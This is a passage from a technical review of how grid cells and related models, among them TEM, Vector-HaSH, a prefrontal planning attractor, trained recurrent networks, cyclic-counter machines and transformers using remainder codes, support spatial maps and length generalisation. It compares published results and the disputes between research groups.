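In tests of memory, Vector-HaSH did better than a network with the same layout in which backpropagation could adjust every connection. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the fixed scaffold is "a key inductive bias" for a large and reliable memory. This is a narrower claim than that the scaffold helps a learner to generalise. On a floor, neighbouring scaffold states stand for neighbouring places, so the grid supports inference as well as storage. For a sequence of events with no spatial layout, the researchers allow an arbitrary path through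 the grid. The scaffold then keeps the events in order but adds no knowledge of how they relate, so Vector-HaSH could remember who the uncles were but could not learn how the relation "uncle" works, as TEM could.

Ila Fiete, the senior researcher, calls it a "first-draft model" in MIT's *How one brain circuit encodes memories both places and events*. A later version, in *Slow synaptic plasticity from the hippocampus underlies gradual mapping and fragmentation*, relaxes some of the fixed parts. It changes how the connections from the hippocampus to the grid cells are learned and adds a second, slower kind of learning, to explain why grid cells map some new spaces gradually and in pieces. Real grids break up in this way in the hairpin maze.

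### Planning with the map

A learner that knows what lies in each direction must still choose where to go. The sweeps of grid-cell activity reach only a short way ahead, so longer plans probably need another mechanism. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) suggests one based on the finding that separate groups of prefrontal neurons can represent different steps of a future sequence at the same time.

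In the "spacetime attractor", each neuron represents being at a certain place after a certain number of moves. Neurons excite each other if they represent places one move apart at consecutive steps, and neurons for different places at the same step inhibit each other. The neurons for "now" receive the present position as input, and the neurons for each future step receive the expected rewards. The network's activity settles into a pattern representing a single connected path that collects as much reward as possible. As the animal follows this path, the pattern shifts forward one step with each move.

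Representing each future time separately matters when rewards are available only at certain times. Suppose someone has a restaurant reservation in two hours and a cinema ticket for four hours from now. A successor representation adds up all future visits to each place, so it can't distinguish arriving at the cinema in two hours from arriving in four. The attractor receives the restaurant's reward only at two hours and the cinema's only at four, and finds a path that fits both.

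Jensen and colleagues compared the models on four simulated tasks. A simple model-free learner succeeded only when the goal never moved. The successor representation also succeeded when the goal changed between trials, but not when it moved during a trial. The attractor could intercept a moving goal. It also did best in the hardest task, in which every place had a different random reward, positive or negative, at each moment.

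The researchers then trained ordinary recurrent networks on the hardest task, without building in the attractor. The networks developed separate representations of future steps, and the connections between consecutive steps matched the layout of the maze, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation with the layouts of other mazes was 0.72, so the match is less striking than 0.91 suggests. Networks trained on the easier tasks did not reliably learn this solution, which needs more neurons and connections. An animal in a maze with one fixed goal may therefore not need this solution, which would fit the finding that mice without a cortex succeed.

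Networks could also plan when the maze changed on every trial. Their connections contained every move that was possible in at least one maze, and an input signal for each wall suppressed the neurons for moves through it. After training, the networks could handle a new layout without changing any connections, and did almost as well as networks trained in a single maze.

The *eLife* editors who published the work by Jensen and colleagues rated its evidence "compelling". That evidence consists of simulations and their agreement with earlier recordings, so the main biological tests are still to come. In one such test, researchers would activate the neurons for a place three steps ahead, which should make the animal more likely to be there three steps later, not immediately.

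### What each model can carry into a new world

The models differ mainly in how much structure they start with and which part of the world is allowed to change:

| Model | What it is given | What it learns | What can be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEM | Separate codes for position and sensation, several modules, labelled actions | What each action does, then what is at each place | Items, their arrangement and untried links |
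| Successor representation | Places it can tell apart | How often it will visit each place, given its habits | Rewards |
| Clone-structured graph | A stock of hidden states for each sight, numbered actions | Which states lead to which | Routes, including those between areas explored separately |
| Vector-HaSH | Grid modules and a rule for moving through their states | What is at each position | Landmarks, and routes across a flat space |
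| Spacetime attractor | Present position, rewards at each time and any changes to the walls | The possible moves, if the designer has not set them | Goals, their timing and the layout of walls |

A complete learner would need several of these abilities. It might use clones to tell similar corridors apart, something like TEM to predict the untried links, and the attractor to choose a route. These parts might not work together, because each needs inputs that another would have to supply. The attractor, for instance, needs the learner's current location and the expected rewards, and both are hard to work out in an unfamiliar place.

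Deciding which structure to apply is easier for TEM than for an animal, because the researchers trained it on many worlds of one kind and then tested it on another of the same kind. An animal or a robot in a new place would first have to discover whether it was in an open field, a branching tunnel or a loop. If it chose wrongly, it would make confident but incorrect predictions. For example, if going north, east, south and west in a building led up a ramp to another floor, TEM's knowledge of flat spaces would lead it to predict that it was back where it started.

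## Do networks trained to navigate develop grid cells, and what does that show?

The designers of Vector-HaSH and TEM both built modules into the position code. If a network without such built-in structure developed grid cells simply by learning to navigate, that would suggest that grids are a good solution for machines as well as rats. Two groups reported such results in 2018. Researchers have argued since then about how much of the result came from the task and how much from the groups' setup.

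### The 2018 networks

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network, in which 100 units feed back into one another. At each step the network received a simulated animal's speed and direction, and two output units were trained to give the animal's *x* and *y* coordinates. Training also penalised high activity and large weights on the input and output connections.

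Some units fired at several spots in a regular lattice. Others fired in parallel bands or along a wall, as some entorhinal cells do. But the lattice depended on the shape of the arena. It was usually rectangular in a square arena and nearly triangular only in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas rats have triangular grids even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei replied that laboratory rats have usually known other enclosures, and suggested raising rats in a single square one to see whether their grids turn out square. Rats raised inside opaque spheres still developed grid cells, which makes it less likely that the pattern merely reflects an animal's early surroundings.

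Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, gave their network a different target in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. A simulated rat wandered around a square arena 2.2 metres across. From the rat's velocity, the network had to reproduce the activity of artificial place cells and of head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a particular way. The researchers calculated the correct activity from the rat's true position and heading. Signals passed from a recurrent layer of 128 units through a layer of 512 linear units to the outputs. At every training step, the researchers silenced a random half of the linear layer, a technique called dropout that stops a network from relying too heavily on any one unit.

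After 15 seconds of wandering, the trained network's estimate of its position was off by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 for an untrained one. In the linear layer, 129 of the 512 units (25.2 per cent) had a significantly hexagonal firing pattern. Their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 centimetres, each about 1.5 times the last, much like the modules in rats. Retraining the network 100 times gave a similar share of grid-like units every time. Without dropout or a similar constraint, no grid-like units appeared.

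The recurrent layer did the path integration in this network. The grid-like units came after that layer and did not feed back into it, so they could represent the network's estimate of the rat's position but not update it. Dorrell and Whittington also relay a concern from Ben Sorscher and co-workers that these units may be no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

### An agent that takes shortcuts

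DeepMind (2018) presented the next step as a test of the theory that grid cells let an animal head straight for a remembered goal. Banino's team combined the network with a vision system and a second recurrent network, which learned by reinforcement to choose movements. When the agent reached a goal, it stored the linear layer's activity. The researchers then moved the agent to a random place, and it had to find its way back with the stored activity and the layer's current activity as inputs. The agent earned 10 points each time it reached the goal.

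One comparison agent received the exact activity of artificial place cells instead. Another, the baseline, had neither code and learned from what it saw, its past actions and its rewards. The average scores over 100 episodes were:

| Test | Grid agent | Place-cell agent | Baseline agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rooms | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 |
| Several rooms with doors that open and close | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 |
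| Larger maze, no further training | 366.5 | 175.7 | 219.4 |
| Version of Tolman's sunburst maze | 124.1 | 60.9 | 59.7 |

The scores in the larger maze cannot be compared with the others because those episodes lasted more than twice as long. A professional human player scored 261 in the first test and 240.5 in the second after 10 practice episodes in each, whereas the agents had trained for a billion steps.

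In the sunburst test, only one of five parallel corridors was open until the agent first found the goal. When the rest opened, the grid agent preferred the most direct ones. Another maze had a short corridor that stayed closed at both ends throughout training, so no agent had seen inside it. The grid and place-cell agents did about equally well on the longer routes. When the researchers opened the short corridor, the grid agent used it and the others kept to the route they knew.

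The format of the position code seems to matter. The place-cell agent received its exact position, so better information about position can't explain the grid agent's advantage. Banino and colleagues also built an agent with the same trained network that read the network's place-cell outputs instead of its linear layer, and it did substantially worse than the grid agent.

It is much less clear that the hexagons matter. In the agent's version of the network, only 21.4 per cent of the units in the linear layer were grid-like, and the rest included border and head-direction units. When the researchers silenced the most grid-like quarter of the stored goal code, the agent scored 126.1, compared with 152.5 when they silenced a random quarter. The researchers suggest that the difference was small because the agents trained with the incomplete code and could partly adapt to it. None of the comparison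 agents had an equally accurate linear layer without grids, which would be needed to show that the grid pattern itself helped.

### Why one kind of target produces hexagons

Sorscher and co-workers proposed an explanation in 2019 and developed it in a longer paper in 2023. They trained recurrent networks to reproduce the activity of place cells whose fields had an unusual shape, called a difference of Gaussians. This shape is a plain Gaussian, which is a smooth bump of activity, minus a wider, shallower one, leaving a peak surrounded by a ring of suppression. Yedidyah Dordek and co-workers had shown in 2016 that mathematically compressing the activity of such cells, without allowing negative values, yields hexagonal patterns.

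The explanation begins with the fact that any pattern on a floor is a sum of waves of different lengths. A network with limited resources does best if it represents the waves that contribute most to its target. For a difference of Gaussians, the contribution of each wave is

exp(−σ₁²*k*²/2) − exp(−σ₂²*k*²/2)

where σ₁ is the width of the central bump, σ₂ is the width of the wider one, and *k* is 2π divided by the wavelength. Very long waves hardly change across the field, so the peak and the ring cancel. Very short waves go up and down several times within the peak and average out. Only the waves in between contribute much. If σ₁ is 10 centimetres and σ₂ is 20, the contributions are:

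| Wavelength | Plain Gaussian | Difference of Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| 200 cm | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| 100 cm | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 65 cm | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 40 cm | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 20 cm | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Longer waves always contribute more to the plain Gaussian, so it has no preferred wavelength. The difference of Gaussians is a band-pass filter that peaks at a wavelength near 65 centimetres.

Waves of the preferred length can run in any direction, so the wavelength alone doesn't determine the lattice. Two waves at right angles produce a square grid, and Dordek's group found square grids when they allowed negative activity. Real neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so the sum of the waves has to stay at or above zero. The simplest way to keep it there is to add constant background activity, but this doesn't help reproduce a balanced difference of Gaussians, which has no constant part.

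Suppose each wave swings between +1 and −1. Two waves at right angles add up to 2 at their highest point and −2 at their lowest, so the cell needs a background of 2 to keep its firing rate from going negative. Three waves with directions 60 degrees apart, lined up so that their crests meet, reach 3 but fall only to −1.5. They form a hexagonal pattern, which needs a background of only 1.5 and includes one more useful wave.

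Sorscher's group reached the same conclusion by looking at how waves interact in threes. Cutting off negative values mixes each pair of waves to create new ones. If the original two are 60 degrees apart, one of the new waves has the same wavelength and falls inside the preferred band. If they are at right angles, the new wavelengths are too short by a factor of about 1.4. A hexagonal pattern therefore reinforces itself in a way that a square one does not. This may partly explain why Cueva and Wei, whose units could have negative activity, found rectangular lattices.

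### The dispute over the target

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, objected that the grids came from the training target, not the task. They trained networks with many different settings and reported that the networks "almost always" learned to integrate paths but "almost never" developed grid-like units, unless researchers had chosen and tuned the target to produce them. Even then, the units lacked key properties of real grid cells. They concluded that such networks can't be expected to model the brain accurately unless researchers add a great deal of inductive bias.

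Sorscher's group published a rebuttal, and Schaeffer and co-workers answered it twice. One answer, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), argues that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what it explains. Sorscher's theory explains well why a certain target leads to hexagons. Schaeffer's results suggest that without such a target, path integration rarely produces them. Dorrell and Whittington don't think the need for tuning is fatal, because the brain could have the right settings. They worry more about the target itself. Recorded place cells fit a plain Gaussian better than a difference of Gaussians, and many of the more realistic place fields don't produce grids in this framework. The theory is incomplete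 at best, because it explains a real pattern by an input nobody has observed.

Another group of models has no place-cell target of this kind. They ask instead that equal steps across the floor produce equal changes in the code, at least for short steps:

‖*g*(*x* + Δ*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖ = *s*‖Δ*x*‖

where *s* is a constant. This property is called conformal isometry. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, found it crucial for hexagonal patterns in several types of recurrent network.

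Dorrell and Whittington show that a common version of this requirement is another band-pass filter. The designer must choose how short a "short step" is. Waves much longer than that distance hardly change over it, so they do little to separate nearby positions. Very short waves fail to keep nearby positions similar. The chosen distance therefore determines the grid's spacing. This approach is still easier to defend than the difference of Gaussians, because an animal that has to judge distances could benefit from a code that changes evenly as it moves.

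### Accuracy, alignment and several modules

A theory of grid cells has to explain the hexagonal pattern in a single cell, as well as why cells in the same module share an orientation and why there are several modules. In their January 2026 review, Dorrell and Whittington ask which requirements produce each of these features.

Accuracy and economy alone usually favour place cells. If there are more neurons than positions to tell apart, the best code gives each position its own cells. Some models with these two goals produce hexagonal grids with the help of a band-pass filter, but the grids fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, which recordings don't show. Shifted copies of one grid are a poor choice if accuracy is all that matters, because the activity of the whole module repeats after one grid spacing and so can't distinguish positions that far apart. Rotating some of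 the grids would remove this ambiguity.

Path integration explains the alignment. Dorrell and his co-workers required that a step Δ*x* change the code in the same way wherever the animal is:

*g*(*x* + Δ*x*) = *W*(Δ*x*) *g*(*x*)

As in TEM, the table of connection strengths *W* can depend on the step but not on the position. A single wave can meet this condition with two numbers, the cosine and sine of the animal's phase, because a given step changes the phase by the same angle wherever the animal is. Each additional wave needs two more numbers, so *N* cells can represent at most about *N*/2 waves. The cells have to share these few waves, and cells that combine the same three waves in different phases are shifted copies of one grid.

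Multiple modules appear only when the measure of accuracy allows for non-linear decoding. In the earlier example with periods of 3, 4 and 5, position 37 has phases 1, 1 and 2, and position 57 has phases 0, 1 and 2, so two of the three modules give the same reading at both positions. A decoder that adds up the evidence for position 37 would still be two-thirds active at position 57. To tell the two apart cleanly, it has to respond only when all three phases match, which is a non-linear operation.

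The measure of accuracy also affects where the code spends its resources. A linear measure keeps rewarding the network for pushing apart positions that are already easy to distinguish. The non-linear measure that Dorrell's group introduced stops doing so once two positions are far enough apart, which leaves more resources for the pairs that are still easy to confuse. When neurons are scarce, the best codes in their calculations are:

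| Measure of accuracy | No path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one field | One grid module |
| Non-linear | Place cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution, one from their own group and a later one by Schaeffer and co-workers. Other models that report several modules had them built in. Schaeffer's network needed limits on activity, a conformal term and a term that separates different positions. Schaeffer's group, the leading critics of the early results, could thus produce realistic grids once they had specified enough of what the code should do.

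The table gives the best available explanation of why a brain might use grid cells. It also shows that random place cells with several fields encode position more efficiently than grid cells if the animal doesn't have to update its position estimate from its own movement. Grid cells are the best choice only for an animal or machine that needs to integrate paths over many more positions than it has neurons.

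### The torus is easier to explain than the hexagon

In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, first released in 2025, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish the shape of a module's joint activity from the firing patterns of its individual cells. On a flat floor, going north then east leads to the same place as going east then north, and every step can be undone. If the neural code must obey the same algebraic rules, vary continuously and stay within the limited range of firing rates, then by a theorem about continuous groups, the shape of a two-dimensional code must be a torus. The researchers also derive the torus from geometry, by requiring a code that is flat, finite and without edges, and in which left and right never swap.

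The hexagonal pattern doesn't follow from this argument. The researchers built a network whose activity had to lie on a torus and trained it to preserve short distances. They then varied the size of the torus, which is roughly how widely the activity spreads out. Hexagonal firing fields appeared only at intermediate sizes. On a small torus the fields were diffuse, and on a large one they were closer to squares. Why the brain settles on hexagons is still an open problem, although a recurrent version of the network that integrated paths reached an intermediate size without the researchers setting it.

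The result fits the recordings in which a rat's grid pattern was distorted on the floor but the torus remained intact. But part of the result comes from the assumptions. Requiring the code to have no edges rules out an ordinary place-cell map from the start, because such a map has edges where the room ends. The argument explains what a repeating code for movement must look like better than it explains why the brain has one.

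### Networks that integrate paths without their grid cells

The way trained networks update their position is harder to reconcile with the brain. The attractor model uses conjunctive grid cells for this, and the rat brain apparently does too, but Dorrell and Whittington found no report of a trained network that does.

Many of the successful models learn a separate set of connections for each movement. They don't need conjunctive cells because their designers built the effect of movement into the connections. Networks that receive velocity as an ordinary input could in principle develop conjunctive cells. Vemund Schøyen, Markus Pettersen and their co-workers examined networks of this type and found that path integration relied on units with band-like firing patterns and still worked without the grid cells.

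Tianhao Chu and co-workers found that the network splits movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems. For each, a ring of units tracks how far the animal has moved in one direction, regardless of movement at right angles to it, so each unit fires in parallel bands. The network then combines the bands into grids because its training target rewards grids. In these networks, grid cells result from path integration rather than carrying it out.

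This result shows that a network trained on path integration can develop grid cells that don't integrate the path. A researcher would have to remove the cells to discover this.

### Predicting sensations instead of positions

An animal finds out what it sees and feels next, but it never receives its correct coordinates or a list of which place cells should be active. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (May 2026), Wang, Morris and colleagues trained a network to predict upcoming sensations alone. At each step, the network received noisy, partly hidden sensations, along with the simulated animal's speed and how far it had turned, and had to predict the next full set of sensations.

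The network had 2,048 units, only half of which received direct outside input. The researchers also imposed Dale's law, under which each neuron either excites or inhibits all the cells it connects to. In the main example, 307 units became place-like and 58 became grid-like. Most of the grid-like units received no direct outside input.

Inhibition was important. When the researchers dropped Dale's law, the number of grid-like units without outside input fell from 58 to 3. When they let each unit learn its own baseline activity, which can partly substitute for inhibition, no unit met the standard for a grid cell, but place cells still formed. Both types still appeared when the network received no information about movement, perhaps because it could infer its movement from changes in its sensory input.

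Wang and colleagues trained the network in 1,000 configurations, combining ten levels each of noise, hidden input and speed of decay in the units' activity. Place cells appeared in nearly all of them. Grid-like patterns were more common with more noise and failed to form when too much of the input was hidden. For this survey, the researchers lowered the threshold on their grid score from 0.3 to 0.1. In the main example, this raised the count of grid-like units from 58 to 542 by admitting units with distorted or only locally triangular patterns. The model produced place cells much more reliably than grid cells across ten networks that differed only in their random starting values. These networks averaged 299 place-like units, with a standard deviation of 5, and 30 grid-like units at the stricter threshold, with a standard deviation of 19.

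The same design reproduced several findings from animals. Its grids broke up in a hairpin maze, merged when the researchers removed a wall between two rooms, and kept only local order in three dimensions, as they do in flying bats. These matches are more impressive than the hexagons alone, because the researchers did not have to redesign the network for each one. But the network developed only one module, and neighbouring places on the floor gave it similar sensory inputs. If the grid spacing depends only on how quickly those inputs change across the floor, the designers' choice of inputs plays much of the role that the difference of Gaussians played in earlier models.

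Abrate, Muessig and colleagues (2026), in *From Movement to Cognitive Maps*, trained a similar network of 500 units to predict what a rat would see next, and varied how the simulated rat moved. They identified stages of crawling, walking and running from recordings of young rats, and trained the network on each stage in turn, then on adult movement. Units that responded to place and head direction became more common as the movement matured. Neither training on crawling alone for the same total time nor making the crawling rat's view change as quickly as an adult's had much effect. What a network learns about space therefore depends on how its simulated animal explores as well as what it has to predict.

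The network reached adult numbers of purely spatial place cells only when the researchers added 25 artificial grid cells as an input. This is some evidence that grid cells help form a mature place code, but it is not evidence about how grid cells arise.

Several of these studies compare training to an animal's development. Border units appeared before grid-like ones in Cueva and Wei's network, and place cells appeared before grid cells in the model by Wang and colleagues. Rats show the same order when cells are identified by their firing fields on the floor. But a network that acquires its grids by exploring rooms doesn't explain the toroidal activity in pups too young to walk. Training may be more like evolution, which could have shaped the circuit over many generations of animals that had to navigate.

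### Does emergence show that a code is optimal or useful?

A code can be optimal only for a stated goal under stated limits. Papadimitriou (2016) proved in *On the optimality of grid cells* that in one dimension, the best cells for measuring small movements have tuning curves close to sine waves. With additional assumptions, the best pattern in two dimensions is the product of two sine waves, whose peaks form a square lattice. Other assumptions lead to hexagons or to place cells. To argue that grid cells are optimal for rats, a theorist needs independent reasons to think that rats face the problem that the assumptions describe. We have such a reason for path integration, since rats clearly do it, but not for the difference-of-Gaussians target.

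The problem is worse because everyone who trained these networks already knew what a grid cell looks like and could adjust the settings until one appeared. Predictions about things nobody has yet measured are better evidence. Abrate and colleagues' model predicted that as a rat grows, its hippocampus should contain more and more cells that respond to both place and direction, and the researchers then found this increase in existing recordings. Wang and colleagues predict that place fields will stay where they are when experimenters turn an open box into a hairpin maze, even as the grids break up.

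A failure to find grid cells can also mislead. Schaeffer's group trained networks that could integrate paths without grid cells, so grid cells are not necessary for that task. But a remainder code like that of grid cells is most useful when there are far more positions than neurons. A network with plenty of units gains little from such a code in a box two metres wide, whereas a rat that forages over hundreds of metres might benefit from one.

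A network can develop units that it doesn't need, as the band-cell networks did, so the emergence of a grid-like code doesn't show that the code is useful. Banino's agent comes closer to showing that it is useful, since it found shortcuts that the other agents missed. A stronger test would compare agents with and without grids whose position codes are equally accurate and equally easy to read.

All of these networks trained on movement through simulated space, so we can't tell from them whether grid cells would help with other kinds of problem. Xu, Song and colleagues suggest more generally that designers match the shape of a learner's internal code to the symmetry of its task. A torus would suit shifts in position, for example, and a sphere might suit rotations. They write that whether this improves generalisation in machine learning is "an open empirical question".

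## Do learners given grid-like structure generalise further?

Banino's agent had to find its way through mazes. Other researchers have built grid-like structure into learners that work with strings of symbols, analogies or images. Any built-in structure that suits a task is likely to help, so if such a learner does well, its success may not be due to the grid in particular.

In November 2026, He and Wu described the most ambitious of these learners. They asked why a child learns addition and not quus, and wanted to explain why neural networks trained on short strings usually fail on longer ones.

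### Coordinates and coincidences

He and Wu argue that how far a learner generalises depends on the information it uses to choose its next action. They call a quantity a coordinate if it keeps taking new values as the input gets longer, as a position or a count does. A coincidence is whether two things are the same, so it has only two possible values, however long the input is.

One kind of learner repeats a string backwards by storing each symbol under its position and looking up the positions in reverse order. If it has trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, its training does not determine what it will do with position 41.

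Another kind of learner has a counter. As it receives A, B and C, it stores them with the counter values 1, 2 and 3. To answer, it retrieves the symbol most recently stored with the counter's current value, which is C. It then moves the counter back one step at a time to retrieve B and A. The counter's value grows with the string, but the learner's actions depend only on which symbol it retrieves. For strings made of two kinds of symbol, He and Wu count eight situations, which differ in whether the learner is receiving or answering, which symbol comes in and which one it retrieves. All eight occur in strings only two symbols long, so a longer string presents no new situations.

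They turn this into a theorem. If a learner's answers depend on a coordinate, then for any amount of training there is a second learner that gives the same answers on the training inputs but a different answer on some longer input. The child who had learned quus instead of addition would be such a learner. If the answers depend only on coincidences, the present symbol, and a limited number of internal states and records, the learner can follow only finitely many rules. Each wrong rule first fails at some input length, so a learner that is correct on every input up to the largest of those lengths is correct on every input its memory can hold. The theorem does not guarantee that this length is short or that training will find the right rule.

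### A machine with cyclic counters

He and Wu's machine has three counters, a searchable record of past steps and a controller. Each counter is a set of five rings, with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 states, that advance together. Like the combined phases of grid modules, the rings' combined state repeats only after the product of their periods, which is 2,310 steps, although the rings need just 28 units. The controller is a recurrent network that can move each counter up to two steps in either direction or reset it to zero, but it never receives the counters' values.

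With a single counter, the machine follows two rules:

*g*ₜ = *g*ₜ₋₁ + Δₜ (mod *L*)

retrieved record = the latest one, from a step *s* before *t*, for which *g*ₛ = *g*ₜ + δ

Here *g* is the counter's value, Δ is the controller's move, *L* is the number of different values, and δ is a small fixed offset that lets the machine look slightly ahead or behind. The full machine can also compare one counter with another and learns which records each search should ignore. The researchers supplied the counters and the search rule, while training shaped the controller, including what it writes into the records.

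They trained the machine three times on each of fifteen standard tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested it on strings of 41 to 500. Thirty of the 45 runs learned the task, reaching at least 99 per cent accuracy at the training lengths, and 27 of those averaged at least 99 per cent on the longer strings. They also trained small transformers and LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that help them hold information) for comparison. Nineteen runs of each learned the task at the training lengths. Twelve of those LSTM runs extrapolated to the longer strings, all on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, but none of the transformer runs did.

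The machine solved nine of the fifteen tasks, including five that no LSTM or transformer solved. The table compares its average accuracy over three runs with the best published results that He and Wu collected for other networks. The Tape-RNN is a recurrent network that can write on and move along a memory tape.

| Task | Machine with cyclic counters | LSTM | Transformer | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
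| Reverse a string | 100.0% | 60.9% | 95.1% | 100.0% |
| Write a string twice | 100.0% | 57.6% | 75.1% | 100.0% |
| Update a stack of symbols | 100.0% | 59.1% | 77.9% | 100.0% |
| Write every second symbol, then the rest | 100.0% | 55.6% | 69.3% | 100.0% |
| Add binary numbers | 99.4% | 55.5% | 64.5% | 100.0% |
| Sort five kinds of symbol | 58.9% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 70.7% |
| Work out expressions with brackets | 27.0% | 59.2% | 34.9% | 95.4% |

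The machine sorted poorly because it had too few counters. Sorting five kinds of symbol takes four separate counts, to track where each kind after the first should begin, and the machine had three counters. When the researchers gave it four, one run in three sorted perfectly at every length they tested. The designer therefore has to know something about the task in advance to choose the number of counters.

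### Longer strings and larger cycles

Because the controller never receives the counters' values, He and Wu could replace the counters after training. A counter made of rings of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 states can take 1,062,347 different values. With these counters, three machines that had trained only on strings of up to five symbols each reversed a string of a million symbols without an error.

Smaller counters make the machine fail in a predictable way. Suppose a counter has 60 values and the string has 500 symbols. The first 60 answers are correct. For the next one, the machine needs symbol 440, but the counter had the same value at symbol 500, and the search returns the later record. From then on, every answer comes from the wrong place, which on random strings of ones and zeros is right half the time. For a range *L* and a string of length *n*, the predicted accuracy is

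(*L* + (*n* − *L*)/2) / *n* = (60 + 220) / 500 = 56%

The researchers tested reversal at lengths of up to twice the range, and accuracy differed from the formula's prediction by an average of 0.27 percentage points. This close match is good evidence that the machine works as they describe.

Training on short strings sometimes produced a rule that matched the right one only at short lengths. Machines that had learned binary addition from inputs of up to ten symbols were correct at those lengths, but got every sum of two 100-bit numbers wrong. In those sums, they got 4 to 11 per cent of the four lowest bits wrong, and 37 to 49 per cent of the bits beyond the twentieth. Machines trained on inputs of up to 20 symbols got at least 99.2 per cent of the 100-bit sums exactly right.

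### Cycles or exact matching?

To test whether matches have to be exact, He and Wu retrained the machine on five tasks with blurred counters. A counter could be in a mixture of states, and each search returned a weighted average of records with similar values. All 15 runs still learned the training lengths. At length 500, accuracy fell to between 48 and 71 per cent on the four tasks that depend on the stored records. It stayed above 99 per cent on the fifth task, arithmetic with remainders, which doesn't need the counters.

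The blurred machines had rings with the same periods as before, so cycles alone do not produce the gain. A trained machine does not seem to need cycles either. When the researchers replaced the cyclic counters with ordinary ones that never repeat, the output was identical in all 2,562 tests within the cyclic counters' range. Training with ordinary counters might still work less well. Cycles are useful because they represent a large range compactly, as they do in grid modules.

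Hiding the counters from the controller mattered less than the theorem might suggest. Controllers that received the state of every ring were still at least 99.8 per cent accurate at length 500 on reversing, duplicating and stack tasks. Controllers that received a running count of steps did equally well on those tasks, but their accuracy fell to between 29 and 67 per cent on modular arithmetic. The theorem shows only that training data can't guarantee that a learner will ignore a coordinate, so a learner may still do so.

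He and Wu also found a way to detect the problem without long strings, by giving the machine short inputs but adding a constant to the step count. The machines that later failed on long arithmetic problems changed between 33 and 55 per cent of their answers, while those that reversed or duplicated strings changed none.

The Tape-RNN's results make it harder to credit the grid-like structure with the generalisation. The Tape-RNN did as well as the new machine on the first five tasks in the table, although its designers had given it a useful extra move, a jump by the length of the input. He and Wu prove that a counter with stored records can do the same job as the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with the counter's value corresponding to a position on the tape. By their account, then, the generalisation comes from a memory that the learner can move through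 and search exactly, and a grid-like counter is one efficient way to build it.

The comparison with transformers is also less one-sided than "none of 19" makes it sound. Those transformers had five layers and were only 64 units wide. The researchers gave each up to three training attempts, compared with six for their own machine. On reversal, their transformers with a standard position code averaged 51 per cent on long strings, while the best published one reached 95 per cent.

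### A remainder code inside a transformer

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested remainders in a transformer. They began with a weakness of large language models, which copy random text almost perfectly but often lose their place in long runs of one letter. When they asked Qwen3.5 to copy 300 *b*'s, it produced 79,984 characters. A model can usually find its place by matching the letters it has just written to the original, but every place in a run of *b*'s looks the same.

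The researchers gave the first layer of a two-layer transformer four attention heads with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13. Each head can retrieve a marker at the start of the string and rotate the retrieved value by an angle that depends on the distance to the marker. Together, the four angles give the remainders of that distance when divided by each period, and this combination repeats every 5,005 steps.

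They trained the network on strings of up to 2,000 letters. At lengths from 2,008 to 5,000, it made exact copies in at least 98 per cent of tests on average, whether the strings were random, repetitive or all one letter. The researchers supplied the correct preceding letters at each step, so one error could not cause others. Accuracy on the random and moderately repetitive strings collapsed just beyond 5,005 letters, because position 5,006 has the same remainders as position 1 and the network could not distinguish the two positions.

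A control network used the same four periods but applied the rotations to the queries and keys, so they affected only the attention weights. At length 2,000, still within the training range, it copied no string correctly. On strings of a single repeated letter, it got every letter right but did not stop at the end. Changing the weights can't help much on these strings, because an average of identical values is the same whatever the weights.

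The failure just after 5,005 is strong evidence that the network had learned to use the remainders, and that they enabled it to generalise beyond its training lengths. The control shows that having the right periods was not enough, because they also had to affect what the network retrieved. This transformer and He and Wu's machine both use one-dimensional cycles rather than a hexagonal pattern, so they test the arithmetic of grid modules but not the form of the grid.

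### Position codes that are already periodic

Many transformers already have a periodic position code. Rotary position encoding turns each query and key by angles proportional to its position, at several speeds, so the match between two items depends on the distance between them. This periodicity does not ensure that transformers cope well with long inputs. He and Wu's rotary transformer reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but fell to chance by length 50. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) also describes rotary encoding as poor at generalising to new lengths, and cites earlier work that recommends leaving out position codes.

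One reason is that some rotations are very slow. A rotation with a period of 1,000 steps has turned only 14 degrees by position 40 but 180 degrees by position 500, an angle that never occurred in training on short strings. A cycle longer than the training inputs therefore acts as a coordinate, as He and Wu point out, because it never repeats within them. In Guo and colleagues' network, by contrast, even the slowest rotation completed about 150 turns in the longest training strings.

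*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) adds that although theorists can describe rotary encoding in terms of remainders, in practice it behaves more like a look back over a fixed distance. Some tasks need just that. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) tested a transformer on outputting the symbol from three places earlier. After training on strings of up to 16 symbols, a network with rotary encoding still had perfect accuracy at length 48, while one that had learned a separate code for each position fell to 37 per cent. The useful structure here was relative position, which a designer can represent without imitating grid cells.

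A learner can also generalise to longer inputs without any special structure in its position code. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) assign random position values during training. The model trains on a wide variety of values, so the values in a longer input are not new to it. They report better results on tests of length generalisation, and the method works with several existing position codes.

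### Hexagonal codes for images

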